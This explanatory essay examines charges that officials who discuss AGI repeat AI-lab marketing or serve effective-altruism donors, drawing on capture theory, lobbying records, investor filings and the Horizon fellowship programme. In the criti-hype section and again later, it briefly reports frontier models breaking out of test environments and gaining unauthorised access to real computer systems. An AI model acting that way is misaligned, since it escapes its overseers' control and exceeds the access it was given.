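# Suspicion of industry and philanthropic influence on officials who discuss AGI

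## AGI, effective altruism and the meaning of capture

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Since 2023, officials in the United States, Britain, the European Union and the United Nations have discussed it publicly, some to warn about it and others to speed its development. Critics often suspect these officials of repeating AI companies' marketing, or of serving wealthy donors who fund work on AI's dangers. Most of these donors have links to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good.

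In September 2026, after several leading figures in AI had called for slower development because of catastrophic risk, the US Defense Department replied on X, "Americanism, not effective altruism", as Scribner reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026). Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology". David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly the White House's AI "czar", complained of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of organisations linked to effective altruism. Trump disputed the danger itself, calling it a hoax, whereas the department's slogan was about the loyalties of the people warning of it. An official who had repeated one of those warnings that week would have had to defend both the forecast and their own motives.

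### What AGI means, and to whom

AGI has no agreed definition. Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), call the term "frustratingly nebulous" and define it by the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They give AI systems the kinds of test that psychologists use on people and score them from 0 to 100%, where 100% is AGI. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has defined AGI more loosely as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects both definitions, arguing that human abilities are not general. Hassabis's definition also leaves out physical tasks such as walking.

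Better evidence about AI does not necessarily end the argument. In 2023 a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in an early model. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), people largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as AGI. The paper adds that rival parties know the term is contested and use this to their advantage, sometimes with money at stake. An official who expects AGI in five years may therefore be making a startling claim or a fairly mild one, depending on the definition, and a listener who already suspects salesmanship will probably assume the official means the startling one.

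A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that builds the most capable AI models. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

### How effective altruists came to AI

EA goes back to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) describes the idea as treating charity like a maths problem and asking how many lives each dollar saved. In the 2010s this mostly led people to causes like malaria prevention and farm animal welfare.

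Some effective altruists, known as longtermists, put great weight on the welfare of future people. Because there may be an enormous number of them, longtermists think the harm of human extinction would go far beyond the deaths of everyone now alive. Many came to see advanced AI as one of the more likely causes of such a catastrophe. The main source of money for this cause was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker financed mostly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna and now named Coefficient Giving. It reportedly gave OpenAI itself $30 million in 2017. Many adherents also took jobs at the frontier labs, often in safety, because they thought AI could do great good but could also kill everyone.

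The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was then the best-known effective altruist in the world, and he was later convicted of fraud. The movement had grown steadily until the collapse, which damaged it badly, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). The collapse also gave critics an example of a rich man who talked about saving humanity while stealing from customers.

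Effective altruists object that outsiders now equate the whole movement with its AI work. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, says global health and development has for many years received much more money than AI. Jamil (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, a post on the philosopher Peter Singer's newsletter, credits the movement's donors with directing $1.4 billion to charities that they expect to save over 340,000 lives. This is a fair answer to the charge that effective altruism is only an AI lobby, but it does little to address suspicion of an official whose salary or research budget came from the movement's AI funding.

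### Capture, from Stigler onwards

The formal name for the accusation is regulatory capture. Discussions of it usually start with the Chicago economist George Stigler, although his famous article never used the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation, which then operates mainly for their benefit. Firms lack the state's power to coerce people, so they try to get the state to use it for them. They could ask for cash, but new firms would enter the industry and share it, so they benefit more if the state keeps new firms out.

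One of Stigler's examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. Another was the 7,000-pound payload limit that Texas and Louisiana set in the early 1930s for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railways. Trucks that served only one station could carry 14,000 pounds.

In the AI version, the labs talk up the danger until the government introduces a licence that only they can afford. But industry can also gain by weakening rules. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, call this corrosive capture and think it accounts for most of the alarm about capture in recent decades. An official who repeats the industry's case against regulation is therefore as open to the charge of capture as one who repeats its warnings.

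In Stigler's account, officials respond to material incentives. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, by the law professor James Kwak (2014), tried to explain why US bank regulators sided with the banks before the 2008 financial crisis without assuming that they had acted for personal gain. Kwak argued that regulators absorb an industry's outlook because they trust people they see as members of their own group, defer to people of higher status, and listen to people they know socially. He describes a 2010 visit to a large bank by staff of the new consumer protection bureau. An employee of the bank's regulator told a bank executive, "No, I'm one of you," when the executive introduced himself, thinking the employee was one of the visitors.

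The same thing is easy to imagine in AI, where officials and lab staff may well have studied together. But cultural capture looks exactly like sincere belief from the outside, and perhaps from the inside too. Kwak wrote in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013) that the hard part of writing the paper was telling cultural capture apart from "plain old ideology". In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), Kwak conceded the point to readers who had asked how anyone could prove that cultural capture happens.

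Kwak uses the US Environmental Protection Agency to illustrate a further complication. People who apply to work there probably cared about the environment already, and critics sometimes say environmental groups have captured the agency. A government body for AI safety will likewise attract people who already worry about AI, whoever funds the field.

The other soft form of capture works through information. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner uses "information capture" to describe how groups overwhelm an agency with complex submissions, knowing that the law obliges it to consider them all. A simpler kind of dependence matters more for AGI. The labs know things about their models that governments do not. Policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to those who have it, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) notes that the dominant tech companies that supply it have interests of their own.

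### A test for the charge

With this many mechanisms available, one can make almost any official look captured by somebody. Carpenter and Moss wrote partly to stop this. They ask anyone who alleges capture to provide:

1. A defeasible account of the public interest, meaning one that evidence or argument could overturn.
2. A shift in policy away from that interest and towards the interested party.
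3. Action and intent by that party, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

A company's benefit or motive is not enough to prove capture, since every policy benefits someone and a motive doesn't show that the company succeeded. Carpenter and Moss discuss a much-quoted letter of 1892 in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new federal railway commission, because it would come to take the railways' view. The letter shows only that one interested lawyer expected capture, though scholars have cited it ever since as proof that capture happened.

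Carpenter and Moss apply the same standard to cultural capture, which requires that firms set out to shape the climate of opinion for private gain and at the public's expense. They also accept that groups outside the regulated industry, such as unions or activists, can capture regulators. This matters for AI because it means the concept can apply to philanthropists as well as companies.

One objection is that the test is too hard to meet, because people who intend to skew policy rarely say so in writing. Requiring evidence of intent therefore favours those who are discreet. Carpenter and Moss admit that they will miss some real cases, but think it is more common to see capture where there is none. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, also treats capture as a matter of degree and suggests using the laws a legislature has passed to represent the public interest. That should work better for airlines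 than for AGI, because legislators are still arguing about what they want on AGI.

### What AI policy experts reported

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, conducted in January and February 2024. The interviewees, mostly American, included current and former congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers. None of them then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Wei showed them a table of ways industry might influence policy and asked which mattered most.

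| Channel of influence | Interviews naming it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academia | 10 |
| Managing or withholding information | 9 |
| Status (a form of cultural capture) | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

On status, one of the experts interviewed described politicians who want to be near "the cool tech CEO". Another said that executives who oppose regulation dismiss outside experts as old and out of date, and claim that people who really build AI know there is nothing to fear. On agenda-setting, the interviewees described companies warning that regulation would make America lose an arms race with China.

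Most of these experts feared that capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three interviews touched on companies using AI policy against competitors, which is the kind of capture Stigler described and the kind most commentators on AI have in mind. Most interviewees did not think that US policy was captured, though many disliked how much influence industry had. They also suggested 14 different goals for AI regulation, so the first part of Carpenter and Moss's test was already hard to meet.

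The sample is small and not random, and the interviews took place before most of the appointments and policies now in dispute. Wei was also a fellow at RAND, a US think tank, and gifts from RAND's supporters paid for the work.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) takes a much broader approach. It lists 27 mechanisms, including hyping technologies and "Government adopting industry framing", and reports 249 instances in 100 news articles. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, an official's repetition of an industry talking point may be a symptom of capture but does not prove it. The symptoms are also hard to identify consistently, even with a shared codebook, which people arguing on X don't have. Before discussing their disagreements, the two annotators assigned to each article had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had no mechanism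 in common for 35.

### Conflicts, appearances and agreement

Capture is a claim about policy. A conflict of interest is a claim about a person's position, and it is much easier to check.

An official has an actual conflict of interest if they stand to gain or lose from a decision they help to make, for instance because they own shares in a lab and are writing rules for it. US law makes it a crime for executive-branch employees to take part in such a matter without a waiver or exemption. Officials usually resolve the conflict by selling the shares or recusing themselves. An official has an apparent conflict if a reasonable person who knew the facts would doubt their impartiality, for instance because the lab recently employed them. Federal ethics rules cover this too, but an agency may let the official take part if it decides that its need for their work outweighs the concern about their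 impartiality. Neither kind of conflict means that the official has favoured anyone.

Mere agreement is a separate case. An official may agree with a foundation that AGI could be catastrophic, or with a lab's lobbyists that America must build it first. If the official has no tie to the group in question, the agreement shows only a shared opinion.

Some cases are hard to classify. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that industry can support "people who genuinely have ideological commitments that happen to line up with theirs" instead of paying anyone to change their view. The staffer was talking about academics, but the point applies equally to corporate and philanthropic funders of government staff. Their money affects who takes part in policymaking, even if nobody lies or changes their mind. So neither sincerity nor the existence of a grant is enough to show whether an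 official has been captured.

Perceived capture is the belief that an official speaks for a company or donor. This belief can arise without any of these ties, and it can discredit an official even if it is false.

### Two accusations, often made as one

The first accusation is that officials repeat lab marketing. On this view, AGI is a sales pitch, and even a frightening forecast advertises the product. The historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" sums up this argument. The second accusation is that officials serve philanthropic funders, who have paid for research, training and sometimes staff behind AI policy.

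Critics on both sides of politics conflate these ideas. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that Trump's allies were trying to make Dario Amodei, who runs a frontier lab, the face of AI "doomerism". From the left, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that Silicon Valley's elite embraced EA because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build.

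The suspicion has some basis, because some of the same people have ties to both AI companies and effective altruism (EA). Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a leading proponent of EA who works at the company. eNCA describes her brother, Dario Amodei, as a key figure in EA's early days, though he now distances himself from it. Labs and donors also use the same vocabulary of AGI and catastrophe, so observers can rarely tell from an official's speech alone where the ideas came from.

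The interests of labs and donors can still diverge sharply. A lab sells AI, so a rule that stops it training its next model costs it money, whatever its staff believe about extinction. A donor whose main aim is to reduce existential risk might welcome such a rule. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Sacks's complaint about the EA-linked groups, by contrast, is that they sincerely push for tougher regulation. The interests of labs and donors sometimes align, as in September 2026, when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were among those giving the warnings.

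Accusations of capture by philanthropists and by AI labs also require different evidence. Philanthropists who fund AI policy work often say they want to change policy, so their intent is rarely in doubt and the dispute is about whether the change is bad for the public. Few people would defend a policy whose only merit was raising OpenAI's revenue, but a critic would still have to show that the company sought it and that the official who talked about AGI was influenced by the company rather than simply agreeing with it.

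## The argument that AGI warnings are a form of advertising

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science and technology studies at Virginia Tech, introduced the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*. Vinsel was criticizing journalists and fellow academics, and the essay was mainly about technologies other than AGI. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI products that cannot do what their makers promise, follows Vinsel in defining criti-hype as criticism that depends on and adds to the hype around the technology it attacks.

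The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A company exaggerates what its technology can do, because it wants to sell it.
2. A critic accepts the exaggeration and changes only the moral, so that a wonderful power becomes a terrible one.
3. The criticism carries the company's claim to people who would have distrusted it coming from a salesman. The critic gets attention, and sometimes funding.
4. Duller technologies that are hurting people now get less scrutiny.

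One of Vinsel's targets was *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix documentary in which former employees of technology companies warn that social media can manipulate its users. The warning is frightening, but if a shoe company believed it, the company would buy more Facebook advertising. Vinsel returned to the fourth step in a 2024 essay. According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, the essay criticised academics who publicly deplore the harms of technology and then choose to study whichever emerging technology is in fashion, even if hardly anyone uses it yet.

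An official can spread criti-hype without taking a company's money or having any other tie to industry. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* gives the example of the US senator Jeff Merkley, who worried in 2021 that governments could use emotion recognition to pick out dissidents in public places with great accuracy. According to the paper, emotion recognition doesn't work, so Merkley's warning in effect endorsed a false claim about the product.

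### Applying the argument to AGI

The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru made a similar case in March 2023, after an open letter asked labs to pause training their largest models for six months. In a joint statement with two colleagues, they accused the letter's supporters of hyping AI by imagining powerful digital minds, and urged regulators to deal with what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group, argued in a 2025 report that companies use the promise of AGI to cut short arguments about their present conduct. Vice introduced a podcast with Vinsel by saying that people who tell you a technology could ruin us all are selling something.

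However, an AGI warning is criti-hype only if it exaggerates, and one can't establish that from the speaker's motives. Merkley, for example, was mistaken only because emotion recognition doesn't work. In 2023 it was easier than it is now to assume that AGI warnings were exaggerated. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reported that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

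The word "advertising" covers three claims, each of which could be true without the others: that warnings attract investors by making AI look powerful, that they lead to rules only incumbents can afford to follow, and that they distract people from present harms.

### What the labs tell investors

If the labs' public warnings were just for show, the labs would probably tell investors something calmer. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, which lets readers compare its public warnings with what it tells investors.

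Risk factors took up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing (Ortutay 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). SpaceX used 38 pages out of more than 250 in its own filing. Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, ranked the warnings among the most extreme that any company has made when going public. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. The filing uses more lawyerly language, describing systems that could take harmful actions "independently and at scale".

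So investors and the public heard much the same thing. This is only weak evidence of sincerity, because companies write risk factors partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, and listing too many is safer than listing too few. The commercial admissions are stronger evidence. In a September draft, Anthropic conceded that the returns on its safety spending were unclear and that it had to keep releasing models to stay competitive, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests against the long-term benefit of humanity. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this could lead some investors to discount the stock.

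One part of the filing does look like criti-hype. In a letter to prospective shareholders, the founders wrote that building AI means harnessing "cognition itself", that anything so powerful can do harm as well as good, and that they had started the company largely to secure the benefits and avoid the dangers. Ortutay notes that Anthropic presented the share sale as a step towards reducing AI's risks. For a company in this position, the danger is part of the pitch to investors, because a careful supplier should be worth more when the technology is more dangerous.

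In early September, with its prospectus expected within weeks, Anthropic promised customers that its new models would interrupt them less often, with 85% fewer safeguard interventions on medical and biology questions. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI, which was further from going public, warned that its safeguards might stop legitimate work. One release from each company doesn't prove much, but if warnings of danger sold software, Anthropic would probably have emphasized danger rather than convenience so close to going public.

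The most direct test would be how share prices moved in September, when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for slower development, but neither company had listed its shares. The share prices of chipmakers and cloud companies would not settle the matter, because a call to slow down gives investors reason to think both that AI is very powerful and that some of the revenue will arrive later, and a share price shows only the net effect.

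### What the labs lobby for

The claim about rules is Stigler's theory applied to AI. If it were right, the labs would back laws that burden their smaller competitors.

Two California bills are the best-known tests of this argument. SB 1047, in 2024, would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm from models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI opposed it and said that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for amendments and, after getting many of them, told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a milder bill that required large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and Newsom signed it.

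Both bills put their main duties on the largest developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and left out nearly every start-up, so they were poorly suited to keeping out new entrants. Anthropic may still have gained something from SB 53. It already published a safety framework, so a law requiring one required little new work from it and made other large labs match it. That is a modest commercial advantage, but it has little to do with small firms.

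OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US group that can raise unlimited sums for election spending) that has spent millions against candidates who tried to regulate AI. Obsolete, a newsletter by the journalist Garrison Lovely, argues that OpenAI's leaders are using the group to defeat regulation while distancing themselves from the effort. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, helped set up the group but says he is not involved in its day-to-day decisions. OpenAI denies funding it and wrote in June 2026 that no outside political group represents the company's views. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, says congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants. Brockman's donation is documented, but OpenAI's control of the group is only alleged.

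The same network does pay people to spread fear, but of China. Marketing agencies acting for Build American AI, a sister organisation of Leading the Future, offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting Chinese AI as a threat. They also offered money to the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who wrote about the campaign for *Wired*.

It is hard to see OpenAI's warnings as a plot to obtain regulation while its president pays to defeat regulators. A critic could reply that OpenAI wants investors to believe in AGI and legislators to leave the company alone. That reply is coherent, but it keeps only the claim about investors and drops the claim that OpenAI wants regulation. It also matches the fear of weak rules among the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed.

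### Do warnings distract from present harms?

*Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes the distraction argument in its usual form, that people overestimate the danger of an autonomous, armed AI wiping out humanity and massively underestimate deepfakes, social scoring and what existing algorithms do to privacy.

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines that portrayed AI as a catastrophic risk, while others saw headlines about present problems, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The researchers then asked participants how worried they were about various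 risks.

Participants who read headlines about catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe, but their concern about present harms such as bias and misinformation stayed high. If the distraction argument were true of the public, that concern should have fallen. Participants also worried more about present harms than about existential risk. In the University of Zurich press release, Hoes drew the fairly narrow conclusion that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems.

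This is good evidence against a claim that critics had mostly just asserted, but it doesn't show what happens in a legislature. A survey respondent can worry about extinction and deepfakes at the same time, but a legislative committee has limited hearing days and a small staff. A senator who spends a year on a bill about superintelligence has less time for one about hiring algorithms. Reading a few headlines is also different from hearing the same message for three years. To test the claim about legislators, someone would have to count hearings, bills and staff time before and after a wave of warnings.

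Legislators reacted quickly when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Within about 48 hours, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. But Lichtenberg thinks Coxon's warning about extinction spread partly because people were already angry about data centres. In a recent Reuters/Ipsos poll, 64% of respondents disliked the rapid construction of data centres and 77% worried about electricity prices. If Lichtenberg is right, anger about a present problem helped draw attention to the extinction warning rather than competing with it.

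Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued that campaigns built on existential risk had until then failed to mobilise people for long, and that concern rose more when messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health. This suggests that anyone who wanted to advertise AI to the general public through fear would have done better to warn about those subjects than about extinction.

### Sincere warnings and commercial interests

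People who take the warnings seriously often reply that the warnings are older than the companies. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), which criticizes recent extinction claims, traces their reasoning to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. The labs therefore did not invent the danger to sell a product, though they could still use it to sell one.

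Some people also give the warnings after leaving the companies. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely, and put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Jan Leike left OpenAI a year later, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026. When someone gives up a job to criticise an employer, it seems unreasonable to call the criticism advertising for that employer. But some people who leave a lab stay in the industry. Leike moved to Anthropic, and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI in the same month as Leike, founded another AI company.

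Current staff have more obvious interests. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. They are hardly independent witnesses, but what they asked for could delay their own companies' revenue.

The most intuitive reply is that few industries advertise their product as lethal. Arms manufacturers do, but their customers expect the weapons to be used on other people, whereas the AI scenario would kill customers and shareholders too. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* satirised the problem before Anthropic's filing appeared, with a mock risk factor in which management considers the collapse of civilisation "an acceptable cost of pursuing its noble mission".

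All of these replies defend the speakers' sincerity, but a sincere belief can still be profitable. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that AI developers really do believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that more senior developers tend to be more concerned. According to Fortune (2026), Marks said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Someone who believes that the technology is dangerous and that competitors are less responsible will see the danger as a reason for their own lab to raise more money and train the next model sooner. The senior staff who worry most presumably also own the most shares.

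Amodei's response to Coxon shows how comfortably belief in AGI's dangers can coexist with the business of building it. As paddo (2026) noted in *I Agree With Jacob*, Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published a plan to keep building. Williams (2026) extends the complaint to the effective altruism movement in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, arguing that it has grown too close to the AI companies. This resembles Kwak's cultural capture, and is just as hard to tell from honest conviction. The sacrifices a lab makes are probably a better guide to its sincerity than how worried its leaders sound.

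### Was Jacob Coxon's resignation spontaneous?

Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced his resignation on September 8, 2026, in seven posts on X. He accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon insisted that the fears were not a "marketing stunt", evidently expecting some people to call them one.

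The idea that someone had organised the alarm about AI already had supporters, including David Sacks, who had argued in 2025 that public distrust of AI was manufactured (Fortune, 2025). The timing also looked convenient, because Anthropic was about to go public and one of its researchers was openly predicting that AI systems would soon be superhuman.

Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* contains evidence for both sides. Coxon had given the *Wall Street Journal* an exclusive before he posted, and interviews with *Wired* and *Time* soon followed. He had been at Anthropic for only months. But this also meant his Anthropic shares had not vested, so he would gain nothing if his warnings raised the company's value. He may still have owned shares in OpenAI, where he started working in 2023. Coxon also told *Wired* that he might go into independent commentary or work for an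 auditing body, and fame would presumably help with both.

Several Anthropic colleagues backed him almost immediately. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Their support is what one would expect if they agreed with him, though it could also be read as coordination. A company arranging its own publicity would probably not have admitted that it lacked a plan.

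Lovely, in Obsolete, dismisses the conspiracy theories, arguing that no astroturf campaign (one that fakes grassroots support) could get 100 million views in a day, and that the AI industry would have a better image if one could. This is a good answer to the charge that somebody bought the audience, but it doesn't show that the announcement was unplanned. Interconnects, a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, concedes that "fear sells" but describes Coxon as having had no idea the reaction was coming.

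The comparison with earlier resignations supports Lambert. Leike's post drew 6.1 million views and Sharma's about 1 million in its first 48 hours, for much the same message. Coxon attributed the difference to timing, after the summer's news of models escaping their test environments. Lichtenberg also cites what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was right or that anyone staged it.

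Most likely, Coxon planned the announcement and the reaction was spontaneous. Anthropic may have benefited, but Carpenter and Moss would point out that this doesn't prove intent.

At least one loud AGI warning may have come from the industry's own political operation, though. Lorenz and Tyler Johnston, of the watchdog group the Midas Project, linked an X account called "John Doomer" to Build American AI, which is on the side that opposes regulation. The account predicted an AI apocalypse within 12 months and posted violent imagery. If the link is right, the aim was apparently to make people who give such warnings look unhinged.

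### How much to discount a warning

A listener who can't tell whether a speaker is independent should give the warning some weight, but less than if the speaker were known to be independent. Some invented numbers illustrate how much less weight it should get.

Suppose the listener thinks a serious risk has a 20% chance of being real. An independent official would have an 80% chance of warning about it if it is real and a 10% chance if it isn't. A captured official would have a 90% chance of warning about it either way.

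In 1,000 such cases, 200 would involve a real risk. Independent officials would warn in 160 of the 200 real cases and in 80 of the 800 false ones. Of their 240 warnings, 160 would be correct, so a warning from a speaker known to be independent should raise the listener's belief from 20% to 67%. Captured officials would warn in 180 of the real cases and 720 of the false ones. Only 180 of their 900 warnings would be correct, so a warning from a speaker known to be captured should leave the listener's belief at 20%.

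If there is a 50% chance that the speaker is captured, the listener should average the two. That gives 170 warnings in the real cases and 400 in the false ones, so about 30% of the 570 warnings are in real cases.

| Chance that the speaker is captured | Belief in the risk after a warning |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 50% | 30% |
| 100% | 20% |

Even a 10% chance that an official is captured makes a warning much weaker evidence. The warning also increases suspicion of the official. Captured officials warn more often than independent ones in this example, so a listener who began with a 50% suspicion of capture should end with one of 79%, even if the official is honest. When Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, forecast in 2025 that AI would approach human reasoning within a year, listeners who suspected that she was repeating the labs' predictions had the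 same reason to discount her forecast.

People tend to misread the bottom row of the table. A warning from someone who is certainly captured should leave the listener's belief at 20%, where it started. It is no reason to lower that belief, though people who expose a speaker's funding often argue as if it were. The numbers are also for a single speaker, and ten officials who all rely on the same lab's briefing should count for little more than one.

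The same arithmetic applies to people with an interest in dismissing the risk. Suppose an independent official gives reassurance whenever they don't warn, which happens with probability 0.2 if the risk is real and 0.9 if it isn't. Their reassurance should lower the listener's belief from 20% to about 5%. If there is a 50% chance that the speaker has a stake in playing the risk down, and a speaker with such a stake would give reassurance with probability 0.9 whether or not the risk is real, belief should fall only to about 13%. Anyone who discounts Hubinger's forecast because he works at Anthropic should equally discount the claim of an investor in AI companies that the danger is a hoax.

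## The 2023 controversy over Horizon fellows in Congress

In October 2023, a group of staff little known outside Washington came under suspicion because of their philanthropic funding. They worked on AI and biotechnology in Senate offices, government departments and think tanks. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had helped start a year earlier, paid their salaries. Critics thought Horizon was placing people who feared an AI catastrophe alongside the people who write the law. Horizon replied that government lacked technical knowledge and that its fellows supplied some.

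### How a funded fellowship works

Horizon paid the salaries of fellows who worked in public offices. Remco Zwetsloot, its co-founder, explained the arrangement in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Horizon chose fellows from a pool of applicants and trained them part-time for about ten weeks in how policymaking works. The fellows then talked to offices that might want them, and each office made its own choice. Placements lasted a year or two. Most fellows earned $105,000 a year, and junior fellows, mostly recent graduates, earned $70,000. The host office and the fellow decided what the fellow worked on.

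A funder has some control over who is available to Congress but no formal control over what they do there. It could still gain considerable influence by picking people who already agreed with it, so much of the argument about Horizon is about how it chose its fellows.

Press accounts usually cite the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 as the legal basis for these fellowships, which is right for government departments but doubtful for Congress. The Act lets the head of a federal agency take on someone from a state government, a university or certain nonprofits for up to two years, and extend the assignment by up to two more. The definition of a federal agency in the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* covers executive agencies and a few legislative bodies, such as the Library of Congress, and allows the Office of Personnel Management to add similar ones, but it does not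 mention members' offices or committees. Fellowships in those offices seem to depend on exceptions in each chamber's ethics rules.

In a department, the agency and the nonprofit sign a written agreement and negotiate who pays. The agency may pay all, some or none of the cost. Anyone on assignment must obey federal conflict-of-interest law, including the ban on taking part in matters in which their own organisation has a financial interest. OPM also tells agencies, in its guide *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, not to offer permanent jobs to people on assignment, because the scheme is not meant for career changes. That fits poorly with Horizon's purpose, which is to help technical people move into government permanently.

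Both chambers of Congress forbid private subsidy of official work, except for fellowships that mainly educate the fellow. The Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts* bars fellows paid primarily by a single company, individual or industry from working on issues related to that funder's interest. A later passage extends the ban to fellows funded by any outside entity. The supervising senator must publicly report who pays the fellow and how much at the start of the fellowship, every quarter and at the end.

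The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) tells members not to give a fellow duties that would benefit the sponsoring organisation, directly or indirectly. It also bars arrangements that give "undue advantage to special interests". The manual's guidance on fellows, a letter from June 1990, has no equivalent of the Senate's public reports.

The rule's reach depends on what counts as an interest. If only financial interests count, the rule stops a fellow on an oil company's payroll from working on drilling permits. If causes count too, it also stops a health foundation from paying someone to work on health bills. Yet the U.S. Senate's *Congressional Fellowships and Internships* (2026) lists a health policy fellowship from the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a large health charity. So the Senate either reads the rule narrowly or does not enforce it.

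Offices accept fellows because they are short of people. *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, a 2018 investigation by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, reports that House offices lost 3,040 staff between 1979 and 2015. Knowledge of AI is even scarcer. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which recommends Horizon to donors, reports that less than 1% of new AI PhDs enter government, and quotes Senator Ted Cruz saying that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" with AI.

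### Politico's investigation

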